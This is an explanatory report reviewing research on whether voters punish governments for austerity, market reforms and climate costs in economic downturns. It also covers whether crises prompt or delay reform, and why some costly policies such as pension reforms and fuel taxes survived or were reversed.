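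Lorraine Whitmarsh, one of the researchers, blames the cost of living, but the dates fit badly. British inflation peaked at about 11 percent in October 2022, and a survey that began at the end of that month found 82 percent of people worried about climate change, almost the same as the year before. Most of the fall came later, when inflation was much lower. Prices never came back down, though, so households may have slowly run out of savings and patience. People aged 55 and over turned against the policies most sharply, and many of them are retired, so fear for their jobs can't be the main reason. Bobby Duffy, another of the researchers, points to the rise of Reform UK, a party far more sceptical of climate action than its rivals. Only 26 percent of its voters want net zero by 2050 or sooner, compared with 53 percent of Conservative voters.

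The evidence that energy bills reduce willingness to pay is more direct. *Energy cost concerns as driver of carbon pricing opposition* found that, in a German survey after the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, people who had suffered hardship from higher energy costs were significantly less likely to support carbon pricing. People who already disliked carbon pricing may have been quicker to report hardship, but the result is plausible because visible energy costs also contributed to the French fuel tax protests and the repeal of Canada's consumer carbon charge.

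In one experiment, researchers told people that climate policies would raise their living costs by different amounts, assigned at random, which avoids the problem of who reports hardship. *Left and right's climate support affected differently by cost increase*, published in The Loop, reports that higher personal costs reduced support among people on the right and made no difference among people on the left. A rise in living costs may therefore have little effect on climate policy in a country where the right is content with it, but a large effect where a party is already campaigning against it.

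## Do voters punish governments that impose costs in a downturn?

Voters probably punish governments that impose costs when the economy is weak, but the penalty is hard to measure and varies widely with the policy and the party. For years, most studies seemed to show that voters didn't mind deficit reduction.

### Governments pick their moment

A government that expects voters to punish it for raising taxes will try to raise them when it can lose votes and still stay in office. Researchers therefore mostly observe tax increases that governments expected to survive.

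If only popular governments dare to cut budgets, cuts can look popular even when they lose votes. For example, five popular governments might be heading for a gain of 2 points each at the next election, and five unpopular ones for a loss of 6. Budget cuts would lose any of them 3 points. If only the popular governments cut, they end up losing 1 point, while the others lose 6. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that the governments that cut did 5 points better, and may wrongly conclude that voters like austerity.

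Real governments behave somewhat like this. *Austerity and Elections* (Alesina, Ciminelli and colleagues, 2021) covers 16 rich democracies between 1978 and 2014. Austerity packages made up mostly of tax rises were almost four times as large in a government's first year as in its fourth. Governments whose main party had done well in the last election adopted first-year packages about two and a half times as large as those of other governments.

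The bias can also run the other way and exaggerate how many votes cuts lose, which is the bigger concern in a study of downturns. A debt crisis may force cuts on a government whose economy is collapsing and whose voters already want it out of office. A researcher may then blame the cuts for votes the government lost because of the crisis.

The best-known evidence that voters don't punish deficit reduction comes from a 2008 paper by Adi Brender and Allan Drazen, which covered 350 election campaigns in 74 countries. Leaders who ran up deficits were, if anything, slightly less likely to win re-election. But the deficit is a poor measure of what a government has done to voters. It shrinks in a boom because tax revenue rises, even if ministers do nothing, and it can grow in a slump despite painful cuts. When an election changes the government partway through a year, yearly figures also don't separate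 the two governments' effects on the deficit.

Later researchers used the narrative approach, in which economists read budget documents and record the expected size of each tax rise or spending cut that a government announced to reduce its deficit. Alesina and colleagues used a collection of about 3,500 such measures and identified the month each was announced and the government that announced it.

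The result depended heavily on how the researchers measured austerity. When they used changes in the budget balance, adjusted for the state of the economy, austerity seemed to raise the vote share of the leader's party by 6.8 percent. (The paper lists only 15 observations for this estimate and 156 for the others, which may be a misprint.) When they used the better data from the matched announcements, a package worth 1 percent of GDP lowered the vote share by 1.7 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They found a clear punishment only when they separated tax rises from spending cuts.

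### Market reforms in recessions and booms

*Structural Reforms and Elections* is the broadest test of whether the state of the economy affects how voters respond to reforms. Its election data cover 66 democracies, and the main estimates use 327 elections in 61 countries. A major reform is defined as a change of two standard deviations in the index of market liberalisation.

A major liberalisation in an election year lowers the governing party's vote share by about 2.8 percentage points. The same reform earlier in the term lowers it by 0.7 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The table shows the estimated change in vote share, in percentage points, by the state of the economy at the time of the reform and by whether the government loosened or tightened the rules. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the lenient 10 percent level.

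| Policy change | In a severe recession | In a strong boom |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening, election year | −4.2* | −0.3 |
| Loosening, earlier in the term | −4.7* | +3.4* |
| Tightening, election year | +0.6 | +7.3 |
| Tightening, earlier in the term | −12.6* | +20.4* |

The two largest numbers are extrapolations. Tightening is usually far milder, and hardly any government has attempted a major tightening in such extreme conditions. For average-sized policy changes in ordinary recessions and booms, the estimates shrink to a loss of 2.2 points and a gain of 4.7.

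The evidence that voters punish reforms more in recessions is also weaker than the study's summary suggests. In a simpler analysis that doesn't separate loosening from tightening, governments lose 4.1 points after an election-year reform in a recession and 1.2 points in a boom. Neither the 1.2-point loss nor the difference between the two losses is statistically distinguishable from zero. In advanced economies alone, the study found no significant difference between recessions and booms.

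They also tried to address the selection problem in three ways. When they used only the 127 elections whose dates the government couldn't choose, the estimated electoral loss from an election-year reform rose from 2.8 points to 4.0. For reforms under an International Monetary Fund programme, where the government had less say over the timing, the loss was 5.1 points. When they used waves of democratisation among a country's trading partners to predict reform at home, it was 7.7 points.

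All three results are larger than the original, as expected if governments normally wait to act until they are popular. The IMF estimate is the least convincing, because countries usually turn to the IMF when their economies are in trouble, and voters may be punishing governments for that trouble instead of the programmes. Almost all of these programmes also began in weak economies, so they can't show whether voters would have punished governments less in a boom.

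How much support a government loses also depends on the type of reform. Only financial liberalisation, such as freeing interest rates or opening the country to foreign capital, clearly hurt governments in elections, while reforms to trade, product markets and labour markets did not. The researchers suspect this is because financial reforms tend to widen inequality. A party governing alone lost about three times as much support as the main party in a coalition, presumably because voters knew whom to blame.

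Earlier research on reform and elections produced much less consistent results. Marco Buti and colleagues found no electoral effect of reform in 21 rich countries. Axel Dreher found that, only in less democratic countries, signing up to an IMF programme helped governments win re-election during a severe crisis but hurt their chances in better times.

### Blaming the reform for the recession

Oddly, the results in the table suggest that voters treat opposite policies alike. Governments that deregulated or reversed deregulation earlier in their term lost votes if the economy was weak at the time and gained them if it was strong, even though someone who dislikes deregulation should welcome its reversal. The researchers conclude that voters credit or blame a policy for whatever the economy was doing when the government introduced it. They had already allowed for the effect of economic growth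 on votes, so this is meant to be a separate effect.

The benefits of a liberalisation take almost four years to show up in output. Voters who reward a government for a reform it made in a boom two years earlier are therefore crediting it with growth that the reform has mostly not yet produced, just as those who punish it for a reform in a recession are blaming it for weak growth that the reform mostly did not cause.

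Some of this effect may come from a flaw in the statistics. The study assumes that each percentage point of growth changes the vote by the same amount in good times and bad. *Effect of austerity packages on government popularity during the Great Recession* reviews research that finds the economy generally affects elections more in bad times. If so, the study underestimates how many votes governments lose because of a recession, and it may attribute some of those losses to reform. The size of the effect makes this more plausible. By the study's figures, a government that reforms in an election year during a severe recession loses as many votes as it would if growth were almost nine percentage points lower, which is a lot for changes in banking rules that few voters could describe.

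Voters could also be partly right to punish governments that impose costs in a downturn. Reforms yield less growth when a government makes them in a recession, and *Macroeconomic and distributional effects of fiscal consolidation measures in EU countries* finds that budget tightening does more economic damage then. A well-informed voter would therefore object more to these policies in a recession. But this can't explain why voters would reward both deregulation and its reversal in a boom, so misplaced credit and blame probably account for at least part of the pattern.

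The researchers think voters don't punish governments for reforms made early in a term because the benefits have time to arrive before the election. Their growth estimates make this doubtful, since few terms last much longer than four years. A simpler explanation is that voters may forget the early pain of a reform as quickly as they forget past economic growth.

### Tax rises, spending cuts and the party in power

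In the austerity study, a package of mostly tax rises worth 1 percent of GDP reduces the vote share of the leader's party by about 7 percent. A party with 35 percent of the vote would fall to about 32.5 percent, which is enough to lose a close election. Packages of mostly spending cuts have no effect on average.

The average effect of spending cuts combines vote gains for right-wing governments with losses for left-wing ones. Tax rises hurt right-wing governments most. The journal version, *Austerity and elections* (2024), finds much the same when it sorts parties by their campaign promises. Parties that had campaigned for free markets and a small state suffered most from raising taxes and sometimes gained from cutting spending. Voters apparently care whether a government keeps its promises, or at least does what they expected.

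Weak governments lose more votes when they raise taxes. A tax-based package in the first year reduced the main party's vote by about 17.6 percent if it had done poorly at the previous election. Parties that had done well lost about 5 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Since weak governments also adopt smaller packages, the average loss of 7 percent probably understates what a typical government would lose if it had to raise taxes. In coalitions, the prime minister's party suffered nearly all the losses, possibly because some of its partners left in time to avoid them. A tax-based package raised the chance that the government would fall early by about 8 percentage points.

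*Austerity and elections*, a summary on the website VoxEU, says that austerity loses governments more votes in a recession, especially when it relies on tax rises. The figures in the 2021 version support this for spending cuts but not for tax rises. After a tax-based package, the governing party loses 6.5 percent of its votes in a slump and 8.1 percent in a boom. The boom estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be a gain, but it doesn't show that tax rises are safer in good times.

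The state of the economy has a larger effect on how voters respond to spending cuts once the study takes ideology into account. A typical right-wing government that cuts spending by 1 percent of GDP gains about 13 percent in votes if the cut comes in a boom, but loses about 4 percent if it comes in a slump. Even voters who favor a smaller state seem to dislike spending cuts during a recession.

### Approval between elections

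Elections are rare, and a lot can happen between a budget and the next vote, so Heimberger and Matzner (2026), in *Fiscal consolidation and political instability*, looked at government approval in polls from 17 rich countries between 1980 and 2020. They used records of announced tax rises and spending cuts to isolate the part of each budget change that came from deliberate deficit reduction.

A fiscal consolidation worth 1 percent of GDP lowers government approval by about 1 percentage point in the same year and 1.6 points a year later, after which the effect fades. The drop is larger in downturns, which Heimberger and Matzner define as the third of observations in which output was lowest relative to its normal level. In those periods, approval falls by 2.1 points after a year, whereas they detected no fall in better times.

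A loss of 2.1 points is modest, but some governments fall before their approval recovers. In any given year, a country in the sample had about a 19 percent chance of a crisis that threatened to bring down its government. Consolidation raised that chance by 17 percentage points a year later, and by 22 points if the economy was weak, but didn't raise it at all in better times. Strikes and demonstrations also became more likely, by 7 or 8 points each, but the state of the economy made no clear difference to either.

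Heimberger and Matzner tried to get around the selection problem by focusing on consolidations by EU governments that had broken the EU's deficit limit or were under its formal procedure for excessive deficits. Those governments had less choice about when to act, and the results were similar. But countries often break the deficit limit when their economies are in trouble, so this approach doesn't fully solve the problem.

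The fall in approval mostly disappears once Heimberger and Matzner account for growth and unemployment after the consolidation. This suggests a different explanation from the one for market reforms. Voters who punish a government for cutting its budget in a slump may be right that the cuts made the slump worse. They don't need to understand fiscal policy to vote this way, only to notice that jobs are disappearing and blame whoever is in charge, which is ordinary retrospective voting.

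Tax rises may be an exception. When Alesina and colleagues controlled for growth, unemployment, inflation, household income and the budget balance over the whole term, the loss from a first-year tax package fell only from 13 percent of the governing party's votes to about 11. Voters seem to resent higher taxes for reasons other than their effect on the economy.

### Are taxes or cuts more dangerous?

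Heimberger and Matzner find that approval falls more when a consolidation consists entirely of spending cuts, whereas Alesina and colleagues find the opposite for votes. *Voter Responses to Fiscal Austerity* (Hübscher, Sattler and Wagner, 2021) supports Heimberger and Matzner's finding. In its survey experiments in Spain, Portugal, Italy, Britain and Germany, voters objected to spending cuts more than to tax rises or deficits. According to Heimberger and Matzner, Jacques and Haffert found that spending cuts during downturns were especially bad for approval, while Ardanaz and colleagues found that tax rises were especially likely to drive Latin American governments from office.

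| Study | Outcome | Countries and years | What costs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alesina and colleagues | Votes for the leader's party | 16 rich countries, 1978–2014 | Tax rises |
| Ardanaz and colleagues | Loss of office | 14 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 1989–2016 | Tax rises |
| Jacques and Haffert | Approval | 14 rich countries, 1978–2014 | Spending cuts |
| Heimberger and Matzner | Approval | 17 rich countries, 1980–2020 | Spending cuts |
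| Hübscher and colleagues | Answers in survey experiments | 5 European countries | Spending cuts |

Findings differ more by the outcome studied than by place or period. Studies of elections find that tax rises hurt governments more than spending cuts do, while studies of opinion find the opposite. Alesina and colleagues and Jacques and Haffert disagree even though they cover the same years in a similar group of countries.

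One possible reason is that a fall in approval can come from people who wouldn't have voted for the government anyway. Suppose a right-wing government cuts benefits. Its approval falls because some left-leaning people who had grudgingly approved of it stop doing so. But the party's vote doesn't fall, because its own supporters like the cuts and turn out to vote.

Timing may also matter. Approval recovers within a few years, so a spending cut early in the term may do the government little harm by election day. Tax rises also come early but still lose governments votes, perhaps because people keep paying them. This is speculation, since nobody seems to have tracked both kinds of austerity from announcement to election.

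Heimberger and Matzner's evidence against spending cuts is also weaker than the headline suggests. The difference between cuts and tax rises falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and they find no significant difference in approval in downturns alone. They also infer the mix of taxes and cuts from after-the-fact estimates of budget changes. When Alesina and colleagues used data of that general kind, their own result about taxes disappeared. However, cuts were clearly more likely than tax rises to cause a government crisis when the economy was weak.

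Studies of protest don't settle the question either. Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth found that spending cuts in Europe from 1919 to 2008 were linked to demonstrations, strikes and assassinations, but tax rises were not. Alesina and colleagues suggest this is because a cut hurts a particular group, such as farmers or students, who can organise a march, while a tax rise hurts nearly everyone a little, and the average taxpayer responds by voting. But Heimberger and Matzner found that tax rises and cuts had about the same effect on strikes and demonstrations, so the difference Ponticelli and Voth found may not hold in recent decades.

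### Votes for extreme parties

A government can keep its share of the vote and still lose many of its voters. Suppose it has 4 million of 10 million votes. After a round of austerity, 500,000 of its supporters stay at home, and so do 750,000 people who used to vote for other parties. Its share is still 40 percent, now 3.5 million of 8.75 million votes, so a study of vote shares would find no punishment.

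Heimberger and Matzner report that *The political costs of austerity* (Gabriel, Klein and Pessoa, 2026) combined records of national fiscal consolidations with regional data and found that austerity lowered turnout, split the vote among more parties and moved votes towards extreme parties, especially on the right. The effects were strongest in regional elections. Leonardo Baccini and Thomas Sattler found that austerity raised the vote for populist parties, but mainly among people it was likely to hurt, such as low-skilled workers and those whose jobs could be automated.

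Voters who are angry about austerity may not punish the governing party at the next general election, so an incumbent's result can understate their anger. In Britain, the Conservatives won re-election in 2015 after five years of spending cuts. A year later the country voted to leave the European Union, against the Conservative prime minister's advice, and Thiemo Fetzer's research suggests that welfare cuts contributed substantially to support for leaving.

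If austerity also drives voters away from the main opposition party, the incumbent can stay in office with less support than before. This may partly explain why early studies of re-election found so little evidence that voters punish austerity.

### What voters say when they have to choose

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides which policies people see. Hübscher and colleagues argue that this is why they find a stronger reaction to austerity than earlier studies did. But respondents in these experiments don't actually lose a benefit or pay a tax.

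People readily support deficit reduction when they aren't asked to give up anything for it. In *The Limits of Public Support for Fiscal Consolidation*, Bremer, Cavaillé and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in Britain in December 2021 and about 2,000 more in the summer of 2022. In the first survey, 65 percent said it was necessary or important to reduce public debt. When asked to choose between reducing debt and improving the National Health Service, fewer than a fifth chose reducing debt.

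The researchers also gave people 25 credits to spend on votes for or against five policies. Each extra vote on the same policy took more credits than the last, so people had to save their credits for what they cared about most. Only about 15 percent made debt reduction their top priority, compared with 44 percent for the health service. Finally, the researchers invited people to contribute to a letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, about whether to balance the budget or help people cope with inflation. About 4 percent wrote in favour of reducing debt or limiting borrowing, and 18 percent in favour of more help. The letter's topic may have skewed the result, since prices were rising fast.

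One British result might help explain the clash over taxes and cuts. When people had to choose where extra money for the health service would come from, their favourite source was higher income tax on high earners, followed by more borrowing. People who tell a survey that they prefer tax rises to cuts may be thinking of other people's taxes, and then vote against a government that raises their own.

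Inflation was much higher in the second survey than in the first, but people's priorities hardly changed. This is only a limited test of how bad times affect priorities, because unemployment was low throughout. Still, the result suggests that many voters are reluctant to put reducing debt first in ordinary years as well as hard times.

Bremer and colleagues also tested whether this reluctance would weaken as the public finances got worse. Some people watched a video arguing that Britain's debt was unsustainable, and others watched one arguing that it was affordable. Each video moved opinion in the intended direction, so people were about as open to one message as to the other. They also didn't connect unsustainable debt with higher taxes, spending cuts or a weaker economy later. A government that wants voters to accept austerity before a crisis can't assume that rising debt will make them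 more willing, especially if the opposition is telling them the debt is affordable.

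## Do governments put off long-term policies in a crisis, or adopt them?

Governments do both, depending on the crisis and the policy. Extreme inflation seems to lead them to adopt reforms that end it, and high unemployment tends to coincide with looser rules on hiring and firing. Financial crises don't, on average, lead democracies to open up their markets. When governments cut budgets in bad times, they tend to cut public investment, the type of spending most like building a flood barrier.

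In economics, the crisis hypothesis is the claim that economic crises make difficult reforms more likely. In its popular form, people refuse to accept pain until things get really bad, but this doesn't explain why they wait if everyone can see that things are getting worse. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, object that this account implies that countries that delay are simply more irrational than the rest. They offer an explanation in which everybody is rational and the country still waits too long.

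### The war of attrition

In Alesina and Drazen's model, a government has lost revenue and runs a deficit. Everyone agrees that taxes must rise. Until they do, the government covers part of the gap in damaging ways, such as printing money, and everyone suffers from the inflation. Two groups must split the new taxes, and whichever gives in first pays more than half. Neither knows how badly inflation hurts the other, so each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Alesina and Drazen call this a war of attrition, a term from biologists' models of animals fighting over a prize.

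Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new taxes come to £90 billion, of which the loser pays £60 billion and the winner £30 billion. Winning is then worth £30 billion. If another month of inflation costs a group £2 billion, it should hold out as long as

chance that the rival gives in this month × 30 > 2

which means a chance of at least 7 percent. As the months pass, each side learns that the other is tougher than it had hoped, and eventually one of them gives in. If the two groups had to split the bill evenly, winning would be worth nothing and they would settle at once. They would also settle at once if both knew who was suffering more, because that group would see no point in waiting.

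In this model, a crisis makes waiting more expensive. If inflation speeds up and costs a group £6 billion a month, the group needs a 20 percent chance of victory to hold out, so the deadlock should end sooner. Drazen and Grilli (1990), in *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms*, conclude that very high inflation can leave a country better off. For example, five years of deadlock at £2 billion a month cost a group £120 billion, but one year at £6 billion a month costs £72 billion. Indexation, which links wages and other payments to prices, makes inflation easier to live with and so delays reform.

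France between the wars fits the model well. In 1922 the finance minister proposed raising everyone's income tax by 20 percent. The Conservatives wanted taxes on goods instead, the Socialists wanted a levy on wealth, and together they blocked the plan. Inflation rose and money left the country until 1926, when Raymond Poincaré's government passed a programme much like the one it had tried in 1924. In the 1930s France had large deficits again, but prices were falling, and the deadlock was still unresolved when war broke out. Alesina and Drazen suggest that the deficits of the 1930s didn't hurt anyone enough to make them give in.

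The group that suffers most from waiting gives in, and that may well be the poor. The 1926 programme raised taxes on goods and on the lower middle class, and cut tax rates for the richest. So a crisis can end a deadlock on unfair terms, and the losers may have been right to resist.

In the model, a crisis speeds up a reform only if the reform would end the suffering, which also limits how well the model applies to policy investment. Closing the deficit stops the inflation that comes from printing money. But getting drivers to accept a carbon price or workers to retire later wouldn't end a recession, so the recession gives nobody a new reason to give in. A recession wouldn't speed up a flood barrier either, though a flood would.

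### Extreme inflation and ordinary slumps

Drazen and Easterly (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, found support for the hypothesis that crises lead to reform only at the extremes. Countries with extremely high inflation later performed better than countries with moderately high inflation. The same was true of the black market premium, which is how much more people pay for foreign currency on the street than at the official rate. Extreme figures usually fall back, but that alone would normally leave the worst cases no better off than the milder ones, so the result is more than a natural rebound.

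They found nothing similar for large budget deficits, large current account deficits (roughly, importing much more than the country exports) or falling income per person. Of these, falling income per person is the closest to an ordinary recession.

Foreign aid may explain part of the difference. Donors gave less to countries with extreme inflation but more to countries with extreme deficits. In the war of attrition, outside money makes it easier for the groups to wait, but it could also help them settle by paying part of the bill. The study infers reform from later performance, but inflation can fall for other reasons.

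*Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) found that, across a large sample of countries, governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control in times of crisis. They were also more likely to do so when they had just taken office or held a large majority, while IMF programmes had at best a weak effect. Some of the link with crises is automatic, because only a government with a very large deficit can end one.

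### Unemployment and job protection

For rich countries, the best evidence for the crisis hypothesis comes from *The Needle in the Haystack* (Duval, Furceri and Miethe, 2018), which covers 26 advanced economies from 1970 to 2013. It uses a record of major reforms, dated to the year they happened, that economists compiled from the regular country surveys of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Many earlier studies relied on indices of regulation. If a government passes a law in a slump and the index moves only during the recovery, a researcher may wrongly conclude that governments reform in good times.

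Economists have proposed so many causes of reform that a study's result can depend on which ones it includes. Duval and colleagues therefore ran a very large number of models with different combinations drawn from about 25 possible causes, and gave more weight to the models that fitted the data better. Each cause started with about a 15 percent probability of belonging in the model, which was then raised or lowered based on the data.

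The probability that unemployment helps predict reform rose to 84 percent for reforms that made it easier to dismiss permanent staff. For looser rules on temporary contracts, the probability that a deep recession helps predict reform rose to 92 percent. The evidence is much weaker for other reforms. The probability for unemployment reached only 18 percent for deregulation of industries such as telecoms and electricity. For cuts in unemployment benefits, it ended at about 13 percent, slightly below where it started. The paper claims "widespread support" for the crisis hypothesis, but most of that support comes from reforms to job protection.

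An unemployment rate 10 percentage points higher adds about 5 percentage points to the chance of a major reform to permanent contracts in a given year. That is a big increase relative to the average chance of about 4 percent, though such reforms would still be rare.

But much of this result comes from comparing countries. Spain, for example, has had high unemployment for decades and has often loosened its job rules. A country like that will produce this result even if its governments ignore whether this year is worse than last. When Duval and colleagues compared each country with its own average and removed changes common to all countries, the probability for unemployment fell from 84 percent to 8 or 9 percent. The probability for weak growth rose from 11 percent to between 18 and 44 percent, depending on the type of model. So there is good evidence that countries with chronic unemployment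 loosen job protection more, and some evidence that a country does so more in its bad years.

They also included a separate measure of recent financial crises, such as currency collapses and government defaults. This measure ended at 4 percent or less for all four kinds of reform. That result is easy to miss if you read only the paper's conclusion, but it matters for the dispute with studies that find crises have no effect.

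### Democracies and autocracies after financial crises

*Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) covers 70 countries between 1973 and 2006. It includes 306 crises: 107 banking crises, 106 bouts of inflation of at least 20 percent a year, and 93 government debt crises. Gokmen and colleagues measured liberalisation with seven indices, each from 0 to 1, for farming, trade, payments for trade, telecoms and electricity, banking, securities markets, and the movement of capital across borders. They tested whether the indices moved differently in the five years from the start of a crisis than at other times and in other countries.

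In democracies, none of the seven indices changed detectably. The margins of error allow a rise of at most about 0.04 on any index, which is fairly strong evidence that financial crises don't usually bring liberalisation. Crises may still lead some democracies to liberalise and others to reverse earlier liberalisation.

Autocracies reversed earlier liberalisations. Their indices fell by 0.06 to 0.08 for trade payments, banking, securities markets and capital movements, and didn't change detectably for the other three. The drop in the banking index was about 17 percent of its average level.

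Democracies and autocracies differ less than it may seem, because most of the estimates for democracies are also negative, only smaller. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that banking is the only area where the gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. When Gokmen and colleagues controlled for how liberal each country was before its crisis, the estimated fall in the capital index in autocracies shrank from 0.08 to about 0.02.

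Gokmen and colleagues attribute the reversals to rulers' fear of losing power. After a crisis, anti-government demonstrations in autocracies rose by about 70 percent of their average, and in the full sample the yearly chance of a switch from autocracy to democracy roughly doubled, from about 2 percent. A frightened ruler may win support from well-connected businesses by shielding them from competition. The autocracies that reversed reforms were also the ones whose rulers survived. But the researchers acknowledge that a government may restrict capital movements because money is fleeing the country. That could be sensible policy, and the study would still count it as a reversal.

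One proposed explanation for democracies is a stalemate, in which IMF programmes push them towards liberalisation and unrest at home pushes them against it. Democracies were 12 percentage points more likely to be under an IMF programme in a given year after a crisis. The evidence for the role of unrest is weak, because strikes, demonstrations and government crises did not rise detectably when democracies were analysed separately.

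The study's formal model gives another reason that ordinary voters might block a reform. In normal times, the voters in the middle support it because they have enough savings to get through the costly early years. In a crisis, they are short of cash and oppose it, as even a patient household might. But in the study's surveys, average opinion on state ownership and competition didn't change in democracies after a crisis, while people in autocracies came to favour state ownership more and competition less.

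### Weaker governments and higher stakes

*Resolving Debt Overhang* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2013) finds that voters move apart politically after financial crises, a change that an unchanged average could hide. In surveys from about 60 countries, fewer people placed themselves in the political centre after three of four types of financial crisis. The share of people on the far left or far right rose in seven of the eight cases examined.

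Governments also get weaker. In the years after a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote was more than 6 percentage points lower than before, compared with an average of 56 percent, and the opposition's was 8 points higher. These figures cover whichever government held office after the crisis, including new ones, so the drop does not only reflect voters punishing whoever was in charge. Coalitions also became more divided. Governments with large majorities are more likely to fix their budgets, so a crisis can make reform more urgent while leaving governments less able to carry it out.

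Mian and colleagues think a conflict between borrowers and lenders may divide people. In a boom, a bank can easily write off a bad loan. In a financial crisis, the borrower can't pay and the same write-off might bankrupt the bank, so both sides fight harder. In the earlier war of attrition example, a crisis that triples the monthly cost of waiting, from £2 billion to £6 billion, raises the chance of victory a group needs to justify holding out from 7 percent to 20 percent. If the crisis also triples what the winner gains, from £30 billion to £90 billion, the group again needs only 7 percent, and the crisis doesn't shorten the deadlock. So the theory doesn't clearly predict that crises bring reform, because the outcome depends on whether they raise the cost of waiting proportionally more than the winner's gain.

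It is less certain that weaker governments pass fewer reforms. After a crisis, financial rules typically changed by much less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, where adopting Basel I, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, would count as about 0.33. After banking crises, the changes often went towards more control, with tighter credit rules and more state-owned banks. This lack of liberalisation doesn't necessarily mean gridlock, because a government that has just rescued its banks will own more of them, and stricter rules may be the right response to the crisis. When Mian and colleagues counted large changes in either direction, their estimates were too imprecise to tell whether crises made such changes more or less likely.

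### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Bad times | Policies | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drazen and Easterly | Extreme inflation, deficits, falling income | Inferred from later performance | Support for extreme inflation, none for falling income |
| Duval and colleagues | Unemployment, recession and financial crises in 26 rich countries | Looser job and market rules, lower unemployment benefits | More job reforms with high unemployment or deep recession |
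| Gokmen and colleagues | Banking, debt and inflation crises in 70 countries | Liberalisation of trade, finance, farming and utilities | No detectable change in democracies, reversals in autocracies |
| Mian and colleagues | Banking, currency, debt and inflation crises in up to 70 countries | Financial rules | Weaker governments, small changes in rules |

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do, and both could be right. Duval and colleagues find that unemployment affects reform and financial crises don't, while Gokmen and colleagues look only at financial crises and find no effect in democracies. The papers also study different reforms, since the seven indices don't include job protection or unemployment benefits.

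The definition of a crisis also explains some of the disagreement between studies. Gokmen and colleagues count inflation of 20 percent as a crisis, and 56 percent of the years in their data fall within five years of the start of a crisis. The war of attrition model suggests that governments reform only when waiting becomes unbearable. If so, the effect of a few hyperinflations would be hard to detect among so many milder crises.

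The findings also depend on how researchers count reversals. Suppose a country makes it easier to fire workers and, in the same slump, stops people from taking money abroad. Duval and colleagues count only loosening, so they would record only the reform. The same country would show a reversal on the capital index that Gokmen and colleagues use.

Governments also reform under pressure from outside. When a government reforms because a lender insists on it, we learn little about whether its voters will accept costs in bad times. The loan itself makes it easier to put off reform while its conditions make it harder, which might be why IMF programmes seem to have so little effect on whether governments fix their budgets. Duval and colleagues couldn't test the effect of lenders' conditions because so few of the countries they studied had borrowed on such terms. They did find that deregulation of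 telecoms, electricity and similar industries was more likely when other countries were doing it and when the European Union required it, neither of which has much to do with a weak economy at home.

At most, the four studies show that governments sometimes loosen market rules in hard times, when doing so may cost them more votes.

### Cuts to public investment

Public investment is much closer to policy investment than market reform is, and the evidence suggests that governments put it off in a crisis. They cut spending on infrastructure and research during fiscal consolidations, and Jacques links these cuts to public support, because pensions and health care have many more defenders.

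Bamba (2019) finds a similar pattern in 53 developed and emerging economies between 1980 and 2011. When governments set out to reduce their deficits, public investment fell by more than day-to-day spending on things such as salaries and supplies. The difference was most marked when the economy was weak, when debt was high, and after debt crises and stock market crashes. It was also clearest when governments relied on spending cuts to reduce the deficit.

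Investment is a small part of most budgets, so a cut that is small relative to the whole budget can seriously damage it. Suppose a government spends 4 percent of GDP on investment and 16 percent on salaries and services, and needs to save 1 percent of GDP. If it cuts everything by the same proportion, investment falls to 3.8 percent of GDP. If half of the savings come from investment, it falls to 3.5 percent, a loss of one-eighth, while spending on salaries and services falls by only about 3 percent.

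The two studies only partly show whether governments cut investment more than cash transfers. Jacques shows that governments protect pensions, the largest cash transfer in most rich countries, more than infrastructure. Bamba compares investment with salaries and services, not with transfers. A government could protect pensions and still cut unemployment benefits deeply, because the unemployed are fewer and less organised than pensioners.

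These cuts could happen because voters never think about the future, or because they are easier to make than other cuts. A minister can postpone a bridge before construction starts without dismissing nurses or taking away something people already use, while cutting a pension requires a new law and a political fight. The country loses a few years of benefits if a project is postponed and far more if it is never built, but a drop in yearly spending doesn't show which will happen.

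Prevention in health care probably earns governments as little credit as disaster preparedness does, because its benefits come late and spread across the whole population. Jacques and Noel (2022), in *Austerity Reduces Public Health Investment*, describe public health as a "quiet" policy, one that neither interest groups nor public opinion strongly supports.

Jacques's data end in 2014 and Bamba's in 2011, so neither covers the pandemic or the later rise in interest rates. Governments have since come under renewed pressure to cut spending. According to heimbergecon's *Austerity erodes the governments that impose it*, EU rules now require several member states to improve their underlying budget balance by at least 0.5 percent of GDP every year for several years. If these governments behave as earlier ones did, investment will take a disproportionate share of the cuts, especially where the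 economy is weak.

A government can defend such cuts by arguing that putting its finances in order will let it invest more later. Haffert and Mehrtens (2015), in *From Austerity to Expansion?*, tested this argument in six countries that went on to run budget surpluses for years, and rejected it. They argue that consolidation changes the politics of the budget, so a state that succeeds in cutting its deficit doesn't regain the ability to spend on new purposes. Swedish municipalities do invest somewhat more in the years after a surplus, but a council with money left over from one good year is in a different position from a national government that has spent a decade persuading voters and its own party that spending is the problem.

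## Why did some costly policies survive while others were reversed?

A costly policy seems most likely to last when the parties that might govern next have agreed to it, or when voters see no acceptable alternative. The state of the economy when the policy is adopted explains less than one might expect. Sweden's pension reform of the 1990s and Latvia's budget cuts of 2009 were adopted during deep slumps and lasted. France adopted a fuel tax rise and a higher pension age, and Canada adopted a carbon charge, while their economies were growing, but they later cancelled or suspended all three.

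| Policy | Economy when adopted | Who paid | Elections that followed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, pension reform (1994–98) | Just out of a three-year recession | Mostly future pensioners | September 1994, September 1998 | In force |
| Latvia, budget cuts (from 2009) | Severe recession | Public employees, benefit claimants, consumers | October 2010, September 2011 | Completed |
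| France, fuel tax rise (2018) | Growing, no recession | Drivers | European election 2019, presidential 2022 | Further rise cancelled in December 2018 |
| France, higher pension age (2023) | Slow growth, no recession | Workers nearing retirement | Early parliamentary election 2024, presidential due 2027 | Suspended until January 2028 |
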